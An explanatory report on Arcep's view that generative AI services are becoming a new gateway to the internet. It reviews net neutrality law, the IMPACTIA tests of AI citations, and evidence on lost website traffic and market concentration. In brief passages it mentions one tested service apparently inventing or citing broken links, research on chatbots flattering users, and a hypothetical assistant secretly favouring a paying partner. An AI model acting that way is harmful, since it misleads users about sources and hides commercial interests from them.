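# Arcep on generative AI and the openness of the internet

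## Arcep, net neutrality and its first warnings about AI, 2018 to 2025

Arcep is the French regulator of telecoms networks, postal services and press distribution. It also enforces net neutrality, the rule that internet service providers must treat all traffic equally, whatever its sender, destination or content. Since 2024 it has argued that generative AI services, such as chatbots and the AI answers in search engines, are becoming a new gateway to the internet. Arcep uses "gateway" to mean any service through which many users reach online content. It fears that the companies behind generative AI services could limit what people find, which services they use and whose work gets seen.

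Net neutrality law applies to companies that connect people to the internet but not to those that offer chatbots, so Arcep has had to make its case through advice and public statements. It started with voice assistants, almost five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### What Arcep can enforce

Net neutrality has its roots in how engineers built the internet. Routers pass packets of data along without altering their content, and the devices at either end interpret it, so anyone can launch a new service without asking permission. An internet service provider could undermine this openness by blocking a site, slowing down a competitor's video service or selling priority, because everything a subscriber sends or receives crosses its equipment. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, popularised the term "net neutrality" in 2003, according to Arcep's *Generative AI* (2026).

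The EU made the principle binding in November 2015 with Regulation (EU) 2015/2120, known as the Open Internet Regulation, which has applied since 2016. Article 3(1) gives users the right to read and publish what they like online, to run or offer any application or service, and to choose their own device, all "through their internet access service". Article 3(3) requires internet service providers to treat all traffic "equally and without discrimination, restriction or interference". Providers may manage traffic if they do so transparently, proportionately and for objective technical reasons. They may take temporary steps to deal with congestion or protect the network's security, and they must obey lawful orders to block illegal content. Article 3(5) lets them sell specialised services that need a particular level of quality.

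In France, the Digital Republic Law of October 2016 gave Arcep the power to investigate and sanction breaches, according to Arcep's *Devices, the weak link in achieving an open internet* (2018). That power covers what providers do, so Arcep could act if a provider slowed down one chatbot to favour another. It could do nothing under this law about a chatbot that never cited a certain newspaper, because Article 3(3) puts no duty on the chatbot's owner and the user's right in Article 3(1) is tied to the internet connection.

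Arcep accepts that net neutrality duties apply only to the network. But it reads Article 3(1) as stating a wider principle, the open internet, under which users may access and share the content and services of their choice whichever intermediary they use. Arcep calls this "a systemic requirement for openness". Its work on AI and the open internet is based on this reading, which is a policy position.

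### From networks to voice assistants and platforms

Arcep first developed that position for phones and other devices. It interviewed companies and associations in 2017, held three workshops and ran a public consultation. Arcep concluded in its February 2018 report that competition between device makers had not been enough to protect users' choice, and that the law guaranteed openness on only one link of the chain between a user and a website.

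One passage concerned smart speakers, which had just started to sell in large numbers in the United States. A speaker that replies aloud often gives a single result, chosen by a ranking algorithm. Arcep called the need to supply a single response "a structural impediment to internet openness". It also saw a commercial risk, since some assistants could already order goods and earn a commission. It gave the example of Amazon, which had stopped selling Google's Chromecast, a device for playing online video on a television. A customer who asked Amazon's assistant, Alexa, for a "streaming media player" would hear a few suggestions and have no way to notice that the Chromecast was missing.

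Much of the later argument about AI is already here. A company's algorithm chooses one answer, and the user cannot see what it left out. Arcep's evidence consisted of examples, which it did not present as exhaustive. Arcep also presumed that buyers know the limits that come with a type of device. A speaker cannot show ten results because it has no screen. A chatbot on a phone or computer could, so giving a single answer is its designers' decision and is harder to excuse on technical grounds.

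The 2018 proposals included letting a regulator collect information from device makers, and letting users delete preinstalled apps and easily access alternative app stores. In December 2019 Arcep moved on from devices to the companies that control them. *Plateformes numériques structurantes* (2019), a note on "structuring" digital platforms, covered online platforms and operating systems important enough to significantly limit people's ability to do business or communicate online. Arcep proposed seven indicators for identifying such platforms. The three main ones were whether users or businesses could avoid the platform, how many users it had, and whether its owner used it to push other services. Candidates included Android, Apple's iOS, Facebook and, subject to further proof, Amazon's marketplace. Arcep listed the threat to open internet access among the harms from such platforms, alongside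 two harms to competition.

In the note, Arcep also argued for rules that apply in advance, because competition authorities act once they have found harm in a defined market, and by then the harm is often irreversible. Arcep (2020) repeated this argument to the European Commission, which was then preparing new laws on digital services.

The EU then adopted two laws in 2022. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and systemic risks, with extra duties for very large platforms and search engines. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets advance obligations for gatekeepers, the companies that the Commission designates under it. There were seven by mid-2025, including Alphabet, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to Arcep's annual report on the state of the internet, *L’état de l’internet en France* (2025). Gatekeepers must let users remove preinstalled apps and must open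 their operating systems to other companies' app stores, much as Arcep had proposed in 2018. This overlap does not prove that Arcep shaped the law, because four of the six foreign and European reports or official positions reviewed in its 2019 note already favoured advance regulation. Both laws were adopted before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so legislators did not write them with chatbots in mind.

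### How a chatbot answers, and what retrieval and agents add

A chatbot runs on a large language model. Developers train the model on huge volumes of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the service picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Human reviewers also rate sample answers, and developers use the ratings to make the model's replies more useful. A model on its own cannot trace a sentence back to the documents behind it, so the first chatbots could rarely cite sources and sometimes produced fluent falsehoods.

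Retrieval, which Arcep says spread in 2023 and 2024, partly solves this. The service turns the user's question into a query, sends it to a search engine or a database, and adds the most relevant results to the prompt before the model writes its answer. It can then link to the pages it used so that the user can check the answer against them, although the service still chooses those pages.

An AI agent also uses other services on the user's behalf. It identifies which available services, such as a calendar, a map or a shop, fit the request and sends an instruction to one of them. It then uses the result to decide the next step, and continues until the task is done. An agent may therefore select the shop as well as the pages to read, which a chatbot with retrieval already selects. Alexa selected the shop in the 2018 example.

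### The warnings of 2024

Arcep's chairwoman, Laure de La Raudière, said on 15 January 2024 that general-purpose generative AI could become a new way into the internet. She was speaking at a hearing of the États généraux de l'information, a French national consultation on news and information. Arcep made the full argument in March 2024, in an eleven-page response to the European Commission's call for comments on competition in generative AI. One of the paper's four parts covers the openness of the internet (Arcep, 2024).

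The paper contrasted search engines, which may return thousands of results, with chatbots, which generally give one answer, "usually provided without specific sources". Users who rely on that answer let the provider choose the content they see. Personalisation could make this worse by showing people only what the system predicts will suit them. Arcep also wondered where advertising would go when a chatbot gives only one answer.

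Arcep's second concern was for publishers and other creators. It coined the term "structuring content generators" for the few owners or providers of language models that might come to dominate the market. These companies could limit readers' access to any publisher that was unwilling to sign a contract with them or could not afford to. Websites might also lose visits, and the income from them, because chatbots would deliver their content directly.

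Arcep had little evidence for all this. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram, and Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were adding generative AI to their products. These facts showed that adoption was rapid. The consultancy Gartner expected chatbots to reduce search engine volume by 25% by 2026, but this was only a forecast, and Arcep did not provide its own measurement of how many sources chatbots draw on. Its remark about missing sources was also quickly becoming outdated, because chatbots were increasingly using retrieval. Its only example of a contract was the 2023 agreement between the German press group Axel Springer and OpenAI, which it welcomed as a possible new source of income for the press.

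Its requests were accordingly modest. Arcep said that neither the DMA nor the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, had specifically addressed the question, and suggested three lines of work that drew on its experience with net neutrality:

- collecting data from the major providers, which could "confirm or refute" the idea that some of them had become structuring;
- setting clear rules for agreements between these providers and publishers;
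- making it easy for users to switch from one service to another, through data portability and common technical standards.

It also wanted users to be able to configure how an AI service behaves. BEREC, which brings together the EU's national telecoms regulators, responded to the same call and largely shared Arcep's analysis of competition.

In *We cannot allow bias to creep into our access to information*, published in *Le Monde* on 2 July 2024, Laure de La Raudière asked readers to imagine a newsagent who has read every paper overnight and offers to sum them all up in two minutes. She questioned how he chose what to include, whether he could recognise false news, and what his own leanings were. She wrote that generative AI does exactly what the newsagent does when it comes between people and the content it has "digested".

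De La Raudière called the development "a fundamental challenge to the principle of an open internet" and recalled that internet service providers may not discriminate between content. That ban applies the principle to networks but places no duty on AI companies. The summary above Arcep's English version wrongly describes the article as a warning about AI tools used by internet service providers. She presented no new evidence. She asked for public training, AI tools that outsiders can audit for bias, openness about training data, and a "right to control our own settings", an idea she credited to France's National Consultative Commission on Human Rights.

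Two days later Arcep published the 2024 edition of its annual report on the state of the internet, the first with a chapter on AI. The same day it held a round table on generative AI as a new gateway, with the law professor Célia Zolynski, Jean Cattan of the Conseil national du numérique (France's digital advisory council) and the computer scientist Frédéric Alexandre. They agreed that existing law met only some of the challenges.

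### From warning to research, 2025

Arcep set out its programme for the rest of the decade, "Ambition 2030", on 21 January 2025. Its tone on AI was more cautious than the newspaper article's. In the chapter on digital markets, *Œuvrer à l’ouverture des marchés numériques et des systèmes d’IA*, Arcep offered no new data but undertook to assess the "possible implications" of generative AI for access to content, and then to look for remedies. It favoured transparency, open-source development and models that outsiders can audit. It also planned to examine how well the DMA dealt with AI services, ahead of the law's review in 2026, and said it might recommend changes if those services became hard to avoid.

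In a poster prepared for academic events the same month, Arcep said it planned to review the literature, carry out case studies and interviews, and test AI tools. On diversity, it added that language models, because they are statistical, favour what is already widespread or easy to reach at the expense of specialised information.

Arcep's next annual report, published in July 2025, had better figures on use. The *Baromètre du numérique*, a survey that Arcep runs with other public bodies, found that one person in three in France had used AI tools in 2024, 13 points more than a year earlier. Among 18 to 24 year olds, the share was 77%. Arcep also cited an Ipsos poll in which 48% of a French panel said they used generative AI to search the web. This was the most direct support so far for the gateway claim, though it is hard to reconcile with the first figure unless Ipsos surveyed a different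 population, such as people who already used AI. Neither survey showed how many people had given up search engines, or whether people who had done so were seeing a narrower range of content.

The report repeated the concerns of 2024 and extended the one about creators. If AI services absorb what people publish, and readers cannot tell human work from machine output, people may have less reason to publish. That would hurt AI companies too, because models trained on other models' output can gradually get worse, an effect researchers call model collapse.

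The case also depends on a few companies dominating the market. In a guest column in the report, two officials of France's competition authority took a partly different view. They agreed that Google and Microsoft held large advantages, but pointed to forces that could lower the barriers to entry, such as public supercomputers and models whose developers publish the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training). They also mentioned DeepSeek, a newcomer that said it had trained a leading model for a fraction of its competitors' costs.

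In the editorial, de La Raudière and Arcep's director general, Olivier Corolleur, asked whether net neutrality should extend to generative AI, but left the question open. Extending it literally would make little sense, because a service that writes an answer has to prefer some sources to others, whereas a network can treat all packets alike. Arcep instead proposed high standards of transparency and auditability, a right for users to configure the service or choose between algorithms, and economic regulation modelled on existing digital law.

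The legal basis had not changed either. The chapter on AI quoted Article 3(1) as the definition of internet openness, but ended the quotation before the words that tie the right to an internet access service, although the March 2024 paper had included them.

Arcep had meanwhile begun to look for the missing evidence. In spring 2025 it started interviewing researchers, companies and civil society groups. It also began an experiment with PEReN, the French state's technical centre for platform regulation, on how generative AI affects access to online content. It planned to publish the results at the end of 2025, but they appeared in January 2026.

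## The 2025 tests of three AI services

Arcep and PEReN called their joint experiment IMPACTIA. From February to September 2025, PEReN put the same questions to Mistral, Gemini and Perplexity and recorded which websites each service cited. The results are Arcep's first measurements of the sources that chatbots cite. They appear in Arcep's *IA générative* (2026), the French original of *Generative AI*.

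### How PEReN ran the tests

PEReN used 800 questions, 200 on each of four themes: politics, science, history and general topics. Arcep's examples include how laws are passed in France, how antibiotics fight infections, what led to the First World War and why creative hobbies are becoming more popular.

PEReN sent the questions through each provider's application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own programs to a service. Because a service can answer the same prompt differently, PEReN asked each question 20 times. Half of the prompts included a request to cite sources. This produced 16,000 answers per service, or 48,000 in all, with 199,888 citations.

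Software then extracted the links, reduced each one to its domain name, checked whether the page opened and retrieved its content. PEReN also entered the questions into Google Search. For questions about current affairs, it added two versions of the prompt, one asking for a source from a media outlet with a known partnership with the AI provider and the other asking for a news site without one.

Arcep reports the results for services A, B and C without revealing which is which, so readers cannot link a result to a company or check it against the version of the service that the public uses.

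### Whether sources appear, open and support the answer

Services A and C almost always showed their sources, but Service B did so only when the prompt asked for them. The services gave between 3 and 7 sources per answer, and asking for sources generally did not change the number. Users had little control over the kind of source, because the services tended to return similar types whatever the prompt specified.

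PEReN's software tested the links by requesting each page and recording the status code the web server returned. Code 200 means that the page opened. PEReN treated codes 404 and 410 as signs of an invented or outdated address, and codes 401 and 403 as signs of a real page that users could not open. Over 90% of links worked in most cases, but fewer than 90% did for politics.

Service B had a high rate of 403 and 404 codes, especially when the prompt asked for sources. Arcep suggests that the service may have made up links or cited outdated or restricted pages. For services A and C, more than 5% of links led to an inaccessible page. Some of the 403 codes may be false alarms, since many websites block automated visitors but let people in.

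PEReN then used another language model to compare each cited page with the answer. A page scored 1 if it fully supported the answer, 0.5 if it partly supported it and 0 if it did not support it. Each answer's score was the average of the scores of its cited pages. PEReN checked a sample of the model's judgements by hand.

The median score was 1 in every test, and three quarters of answers scored at least 0.75. This is a good result, though an answer with four sources can score 0.75 even if one of them does not support it at all. Scores were lower for politics. Service B's science scores also fell when the prompt did not ask for sources, but B rarely cited any then, so the drop may reflect only a few answers.

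Arcep calls this measure *fidélité* (faithfulness) in French and "accuracy" in the English edition, which it produced with the help of the translation tool DeepL. The French term fits better because the judge checked whether a page supported the answer. An answer that repeated a false claim from the page could still score 1.

### How concentrated the citations were

Wikipedia was the most cited site for all three services and all four themes, with up to 19% of citations in the history theme. The services also often cited homework sites such as studysmarter.fr and alloprof.ca. In total they cited 9,206 domains, and 185 of these, or 2%, received 49% of the citations.

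That share amounts to about 98,000 citations, an average of 530 for each of the 185 domains. The other 9,021 domains shared the remaining 102,000, about 11 each. A few very popular sites pull up the top group's average, since only 0.4% of all domains, around 37, had more than 500 citations. Among all domains, 72% had ten citations or fewer.

Asking each question repeatedly may have inflated these figures, a possibility that Arcep does not discuss. If all three services cited a site in all 20 of their answers to one question, that site would collect 60 citations. Doing so for only nine of the 800 questions would bring it to 540. Repetition can also add domains that a service cites only once in 20 attempts. These raise the total number of domains, so the top 2% includes more of them and takes a larger share of citations.

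The type of question probably matters too. Encyclopaedias and school websites cover antibiotics and the First World War well, so almost any system would cite these sources often. Service C's citations fit this explanation, as they were more concentrated for questions about science and history than for those about politics and general topics.

These effects are unlikely to explain all of the concentration. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a separate study of AI citations, found that the 25 most cited domains received 28% to 32% of the citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and 16% of those from Microsoft's Copilot. Concentration is not necessarily bad for users. As Arcep points out, it may reflect the quality of the best-known sources, and useful information is not spread evenly across the web.

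PEReN also found that each service tended to cite different domains. Some domains that one service cited heavily were almost absent from another, so the choice of service affects which sites a user sees.

### How far the sources matched Google's

PEReN compared the services' sources with Google's results in two ways. It first counted the sources they had in common, ignoring the order. The overlap with Google's top five results ranged from 19% to 32%.

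The other measure, rank-biased overlap (RBO), gives more weight to matches near the top of two ranked lists. Arcep describes it only in words, but the usual formula is:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

A₁ is the agreement between the lists at the first place, A₂ is the agreement over the first two places, and so on. For example, A₃ is the number of items that appear in the top three of both lists, divided by three. The value p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls further down the lists.

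Suppose Google's top three pages are P, Q and R. One AI service cites P, Q and X, in that order, and another cites X, P and Q. Both have two of their three pages in common with Google, so the simple overlap is 67% in each case. With p = 0.5, RBO separates them:

| Places compared | Weight | Agreement for P, Q, X | Agreement for X, P, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First two | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
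| First three | 0.25 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.95** | **0.24** |

The last row divides each weighted sum by the total weight, 1.75, because these lists stop after three places.

Service C was the closest to Google, with an RBO of 31% against the top 10 or 15 results. This number is hard to interpret, partly because Arcep does not give the value of p. The chart's caption also refers to domain names, while the text below it refers to full web addresses. Two different Wikipedia articles would match by domain but not by address, so 31% would be a much closer match if Arcep compared addresses. Chatbots also often number their sources in the order the answer uses them, which RBO treats as a ranking.

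Arcep concludes that the services and Google agree little on the top results but share a base of sources further down. It does not say which selection is better. Low overlap could even help a site that Google ranks poorly.

### Whether partner media had an advantage

Some AI companies have signed deals with publishers, and PEReN looked for signs that these deals affected answers about current affairs. Partner sites received between 0% and 3% of citations when the prompt did not request them. When PEReN requested a partner's site in the prompt, the share rose to as much as 12% for service C, compared with 5.9% for B and 3.5% for A. The services also responded weakly to other instructions about sources.

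PEReN draws no firm conclusion from this. Some agreements may not yet have taken effect, and others may apply only to interfaces it did not test. For instance, a deal that covers a company's consumer app might not affect its API's output.

### Whether AI services narrow the range of sources

IMPACTIA cannot show whether AI services widen or narrow the range of sources, which is the question behind Arcep's warnings. Arcep acknowledges this limit. PEReN did not measure the diversity of search engine results in the same way, so Google's results for the same 800 questions might be more or less concentrated than those of the AI services.

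Another limit is that the tests left out ChatGPT, whose rapid growth Arcep had stressed in 2024. PEReN also tried to approximate the conditions of an ordinary user but could not fully reproduce them through APIs. Consumer apps may use different search settings or personalise their answers.

Arcep cites a study that compared AI services directly with search engines, *Generative Engine Optimization* by Chen and colleagues (2025). It found that AI search strongly favoured independent media over companies' own websites and social media, while Google's results were more balanced. The AI services also differed in the diversity of the domains they cited. The paper advises businesses on how to get cited, and its main finding concerns the type of source, so it does not show that AI users see a smaller part of the web overall.

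A larger study, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the comparison that IMPACTIA lacks. It used a web browser, as the public does, to run 55,936 queries on Google, Bing and six AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The AI services cited an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 domains per answer, compared with 10.3 pages from 7.3 domains on the search engines' first page of results.

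Across all the queries, however, the AI services spread their citations slightly more evenly. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if every domain receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a few domains receive nearly all of them. All six AI services had a lower index than the two search engines, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and for ChatGPT only in comparison with Google. 37% of domains appeared only in the AI services' answers, partly because the study compared six AI services with two search engines, and each extra service can cite sites that the others don't.

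Google's ordinary results also lean towards well-known sites. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared them with Gemini and with AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Ordinary search returned fewer different sources, but more from the most popular websites. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), most of the AI services cited less popular sites than Google did, but the typical site cited by one GPT-based tool was more popular than Google's.

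Wikipedia also leads in ordinary search results. According to *Answer Bubbles* (2026), it appeared in Google's ordinary results for 81% of queries, compared with 49% for OpenAI's Search GPT and 28% for AI Overviews. But Google showed nine or ten results per query, while Search GPT cited a median of three sources. If Wikipedia appeared once each time, it would make up a larger share of Search GPT's citations (roughly 16%) than of Google's results (roughly 9%), despite appearing for fewer queries.

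The low overlap with Google is easier to confirm. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* found that fewer than half of the links in AI Overviews matched Google's top ten results. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared Google with four AI services, including Gemini and Perplexity, on 1,000 queries, such as requests for the most reliable smartphones, and found little overlap in domains.

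Arcep's concern is therefore well founded for a single answer, which cites fewer sources than a page of search results lists. Across many answers, however, the evidence suggests that chatbots cite a wider range of sites than search engines offer. How much a user loses with the shorter list depends on how they would have used the longer one. Someone who opens only Google's first result reads one site, while a chatbot may combine four, but the Google user can see the alternatives and choose among them.

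None of this provides the missing benchmark for IMPACTIA's 49%. Zhang and colleagues took most of their queries from topics trending in the United States, and their largest categories were entertainment, society and sport. Search results for French homework questions could be distributed quite differently.

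## The January 2026 report on user choice, creators and market concentration

Arcep published *Generative AI* on 14 January 2026, the day of a European Parliament event marking ten years of the Open Internet Regulation. Besides PEReN's tests, the report drew on a review of academic and official literature and on interviews with about fifty people. They came from companies such as Google, Amazon and Mistral, the newspaper *Le Monde*, press associations, the Wikimedia Foundation, campaign groups, universities and public bodies. The report lists no interviewees from OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta or Perplexity, although many of its examples involve their products.

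Arcep leaves out copyright, which it says is already much debated and litigated. It also leaves out data protection, security and the environment, among other topics. Copyright is the most serious omission, because it determines when an AI company needs a publisher's permission and so how much the publisher can charge. Arcep discusses licensing deals without settling when permission is needed.

The January 2026 report argues that AI services make choices users used to make, and that they reduce the visibility and income of people who create content and online services. It adds that both problems get worse if a few companies come to control these services.

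Arcep's *Do Generative AIs Threaten the Future of the Internet?*, a four-page comic released with the report, illustrates the argument with a story set in 2030. In this imagined future, people mainly search through chatbots, most of which are partly funded by advertising. Louise, who loves trekking, asks her chatbot, LittleAI, to organise a cheap two-week holiday in France. Naël has built a service where hikers share original trails. It would suit Louise, but she may never hear of it.

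### Users and the single answer

LittleAI gives Louise one plan, and she usually can't tell whether it comes from a hotel chain, a tourist guide or a hiker's blog. A search engine would also have ranked the options, but it would have shown her several to choose from. Arcep adds that the criteria AI services use to select and weigh sources are complex, proprietary and rarely documented, so neither users nor outside experts can properly check them.

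The comic overstates one part of the problem. LittleAI does not consistently show its sources, whereas two of the three services that PEReN tested in 2025 almost always did. Arcep measured the number of sources per answer. The claim that people seldom open the sources comes from other researchers, and the harm to users' critical thinking is mostly a prediction.

Arcep also imagines LittleAI making mistakes. It might send Louise on a hike through a forest that is now a housing estate, or suggest a driving holiday, although she has no licence, because she once looked up cars for a colleague. The second example illustrates the "filter bubble", in which personalisation narrows what someone sees. As evidence, the report cites research showing that chatbots tend to flatter and agree with users. Research on that flaw does not show that people who use chatbots read a narrower range of material.

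Arcep concedes that a single answer has advantages. It is easy to read, it helps people who struggle with search engines, and the service can adapt an explanation to the reader's level. Some users may well prefer a finished plan to comparing websites themselves.

### When the agent chooses the shop

In the comic, LittleAI can also make bookings. It might book Louise a holiday with a travel agency that has a deal with LittleAI's owner, even if a cheaper agency is available, without disclosing the deal to her.

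Such partnerships already exist. According to Arcep, OpenAI signed agreements with Walmart, Etsy and Shopify in 2025 so that people in the United States could buy their goods inside ChatGPT. The American version of ChatGPT also offered apps from Booking, Expedia and Spotify, and Microsoft's Copilot worked with OpenTable, Kayak and Instacart. These deals give some companies a place inside the assistant that their competitors lack, but they do not prove that an assistant hides better offers. Arcep did not test agents, so this part of the argument is a prediction. PEReN's closest test, on news partnerships, was inconclusive.

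Advertising could give companies another way to influence the answer. Arcep reviewed how some 30 generative AI services made money in October 2025 and found that most of those with their own interface sold subscriptions, licences or API access. Snapchat's chatbot already included sponsored content in its answers, Copilot personalised advertisements unless the user objected, and OpenAI and xAI had expressed interest in advertising. The comic's ad-funded assistant therefore had real precedents when Arcep published, but it was not yet the norm. Arcep worries that users may not recognise an advertisement within an answer.

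### How many visits websites lose

Naël depends on people finding his service, and many publishers depend on visits for advertising and subscriptions. Arcep's main evidence that AI reduces visits is a study of 900 American adults. The only result Arcep reports from it is that people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked through to another site in 8% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for searches that showed no summary, because people often leave ordinary search pages without clicking too.

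For *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Pew Research Center recorded participants' browsing in March 2025, then reran their Google searches in April to see which produced an AI summary. About 18% of the 68,879 searches did.

| What users did next | With an AI summary | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
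| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Clicks on ordinary results were therefore about half as common when a summary appeared. But the summary may not have caused all of the difference, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words and only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types a long question may only want a fact, so they may be less likely to click than someone who types a shop's name and probably wants to visit its website. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a regression analysis of a month's browsing by 900 American adults, also links AI Overviews to fewer clicks.

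Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University have since tested the causal effect of AI Overviews in a randomised experiment. It followed 1,000 users for two weeks, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%, while users reported no gain in satisfaction, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Because the experiment was randomised, different kinds of search are unlikely to explain these changes.

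This experiment supports Arcep's claim about lost visits much better than the evidence in Arcep's own report does. It may also matter in court. In September 2025 the American judge Amit Mehta refused to order Google to let publishers withhold their work from its AI services, noting that he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". Radsch's *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) argues that the experiment provides the missing evidence, which regulators elsewhere can still use, though it came too late for that case.

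The loss varies between sites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites an estimated fall of about 15% in traffic to English-language Wikipedia articles. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that a University of Washington paper put the fall in search referrals at about 5%, a measure that Google disputes. Such estimates can understate the effect on an individual search because they may include searches that produced no summary. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* mentions research that found a positive effect on engagement at Reddit.

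Publishers' own figures mostly show declines but are harder to interpret. The American publisher Ziff Davis said its unpaid referrals from Google had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). In France, daily clicks fell from 750 to 400 at one site and from about 80 to 25 at another, but held steady at two of the five sites shown (Rijo, 2026, *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400*). Neither set of figures has a control group, so changes in ranking or demand could explain some of the decline.

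AI features also send some visitors to websites. Southern (2026) reported in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* that one site, which had opted out of these features, estimated they had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. AI summaries could still reduce total visits to websites. Even if they do, a site that withdraws alone may lose visitors to those that stay, so publishers could dislike the summaries and still want to appear in them.

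### Getting cited and getting paid

Website owners know roughly what search engines reward, such as a clear site structure, recent content and a domain's reputation. Arcep says AI services choose sources by rules that are more opaque and still changing. A new trade, generative engine optimisation (GEO), advises companies on how to get cited. Naël would have to learn GEO, because an AI answer cites only a handful of sources and has no second page of results where users might find him.

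Arcep also predicts in the comic that chatbots will favour the most popular content and drown out small services like Naël's. The evidence for this is weak. Pew Research Center found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit supplied 15% of the sources in Google's AI summaries and 17% of those in its standard results. Most studies comparing chatbots with search engines also found that, across many answers, chatbots cite at least as wide a range of sites. Naël could benefit from that, although his service would have fewer chances to appear in each answer.

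Large publishers can try to secure a place in AI services through contracts. AI companies pay some of them for articles to train models on and for current articles that the services can retrieve and cite. Arcep reports that only a handful of news publishers have such deals. Some of the people it consulted blamed AI companies for refusing to negotiate with several publishers in one country or with the whole industry, but also said that some publishers refuse to grant access. Other publishers have gone to court, including *The New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023.

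Arcep fears that these deals will reinforce themselves. A partner newspaper would appear in more answers, become better known and negotiate better terms next time, while other papers lost readers and bargaining power. Rich AI companies would also get better news content than competitors who could not afford it. The existence of the deals is well documented, but the account of the negotiations comes from people with a stake in them. PEReN's tests could not confirm that partner newspapers appear more often in answers, and the rest of the prediction depends on this.

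### Crawlers and machine-made content

AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, can impose costs on the sites they visit. Arcep writes, for example, that 65% of the Wikimedia Foundation's traffic comes from bots. However, the original statement, republished in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper The Signpost (2025), was that bots caused at least 65% of the *most expensive* traffic but only about 35% of page views.

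The gap comes from the way Wikimedia delivers pages. It keeps copies of popular articles in caches, which can serve many human readers with little computing power. Crawlers also request obscure pages, and those requests more often reach the main data centre, as Wikimedia explains in a slide presentation. Arcep is right that crawlers burden the site, but wrong to suggest that they make up two thirds of its traffic.

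Arcep sources a second borrowed figure much less directly. Citing a French magazine, it attributes to Amazon Web Services an estimate that 57% of text on the internet has probably been generated or translated by AI. The number comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* by Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Amazon.

Thompson and colleagues collected sentences that existed in at least two languages and grouped each one with its translations. "Hello" and "hola" would form a group of two, and adding the Portuguese "olá" would make three. Of 6.38 billion sentences, 57.1% belonged to groups of three or more languages. The translations in those groups were of lower quality on average, which suggests that machines produced many of them.

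The 57% is therefore a share of translated sentences and excludes all text that exists in only one language. In the web crawls behind the study, only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation. The crawls date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT. Thompson and colleagues found that machine translation makes up a large part of the web in less widely used languages, but they did not measure text from generative AI.

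Other figures in the report do show growth in AI-generated content. The music service Deezer said in 2025 that AI had generated 28% of the new tracks it received each day, and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had counted 1,254 unreliable AI-generated news sites by early 2025. These figures measure supply, not how much of this material people listen to or read.

Arcep predicts that a flood of such content will discourage human work. In the comic, hikers stop sharing trails because AI companies copy them without credit, and Naël is tempted to fill the gap with generated ones. Arcep has no data on whether people are publishing less. It supports the prediction partly with research on app stores, where a dominant owner's rules can deter developers from offering new services. The analogy is plausible for Naël, who needs LittleAI to reach customers, but less so for hobbyists who share trails for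 fun. Arcep also accepts that generative AI helps many people create things by lowering the cost of prototypes and making translation easier.

### Who controls the gateway

Louise could avoid a bad assistant if she had good alternatives. In its third step, Arcep considers whether she would have them, and looks at the computing power, data and access to users that AI companies need.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 71% of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024, according to trade press figures cited by Arcep. They also develop AI, so a smaller developer may have to rent its computers from a competitor. The US Federal Trade Commission suggested in a 2025 report that cloud companies can see sensitive information about the AI developers they work with, including training data, model performance and finances.

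Developers can get much of their training text from public datasets, but records of how people use a chatbot are scarcer. These records help developers improve the chatbot, so companies that started early have an advantage. The largest technology companies can also add detailed data from their other services.

Large technology companies can also put an assistant in front of people who never asked for it. Microsoft includes Copilot in Windows and its office software, Meta has added its assistant to WhatsApp, and Google has built Gemini into its search engine. Arcep warns that such a company could also reserve an essential tool for its own AI agent. The owner of the leading map service, for example, could refuse to let a rival's AI travel agent use it.

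The cloud figure and the product bundling are facts, but the dominance of a few assistants is a prediction, and Arcep gives no market shares for chatbots. It acknowledges that business models are still changing and that thousands of models are available, many of them open for others to adapt. Open models lower the cost of entry, as DeepSeek showed in 2025.

Open models do less to help developers reach users. Naël could adapt one to build his own holiday planner, but he would still have to persuade Louise to install it when she already had LittleAI on her phone. Bundling does not guarantee success, though, and ChatGPT grew quickly without its own operating system or search engine to promote it.

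### Whether an assistant can be neutral

The strongest objection to extending net neutrality in this way is that assistants are meant to select among options. An assistant that treated every hotel equally couldn't help Louise choose one.

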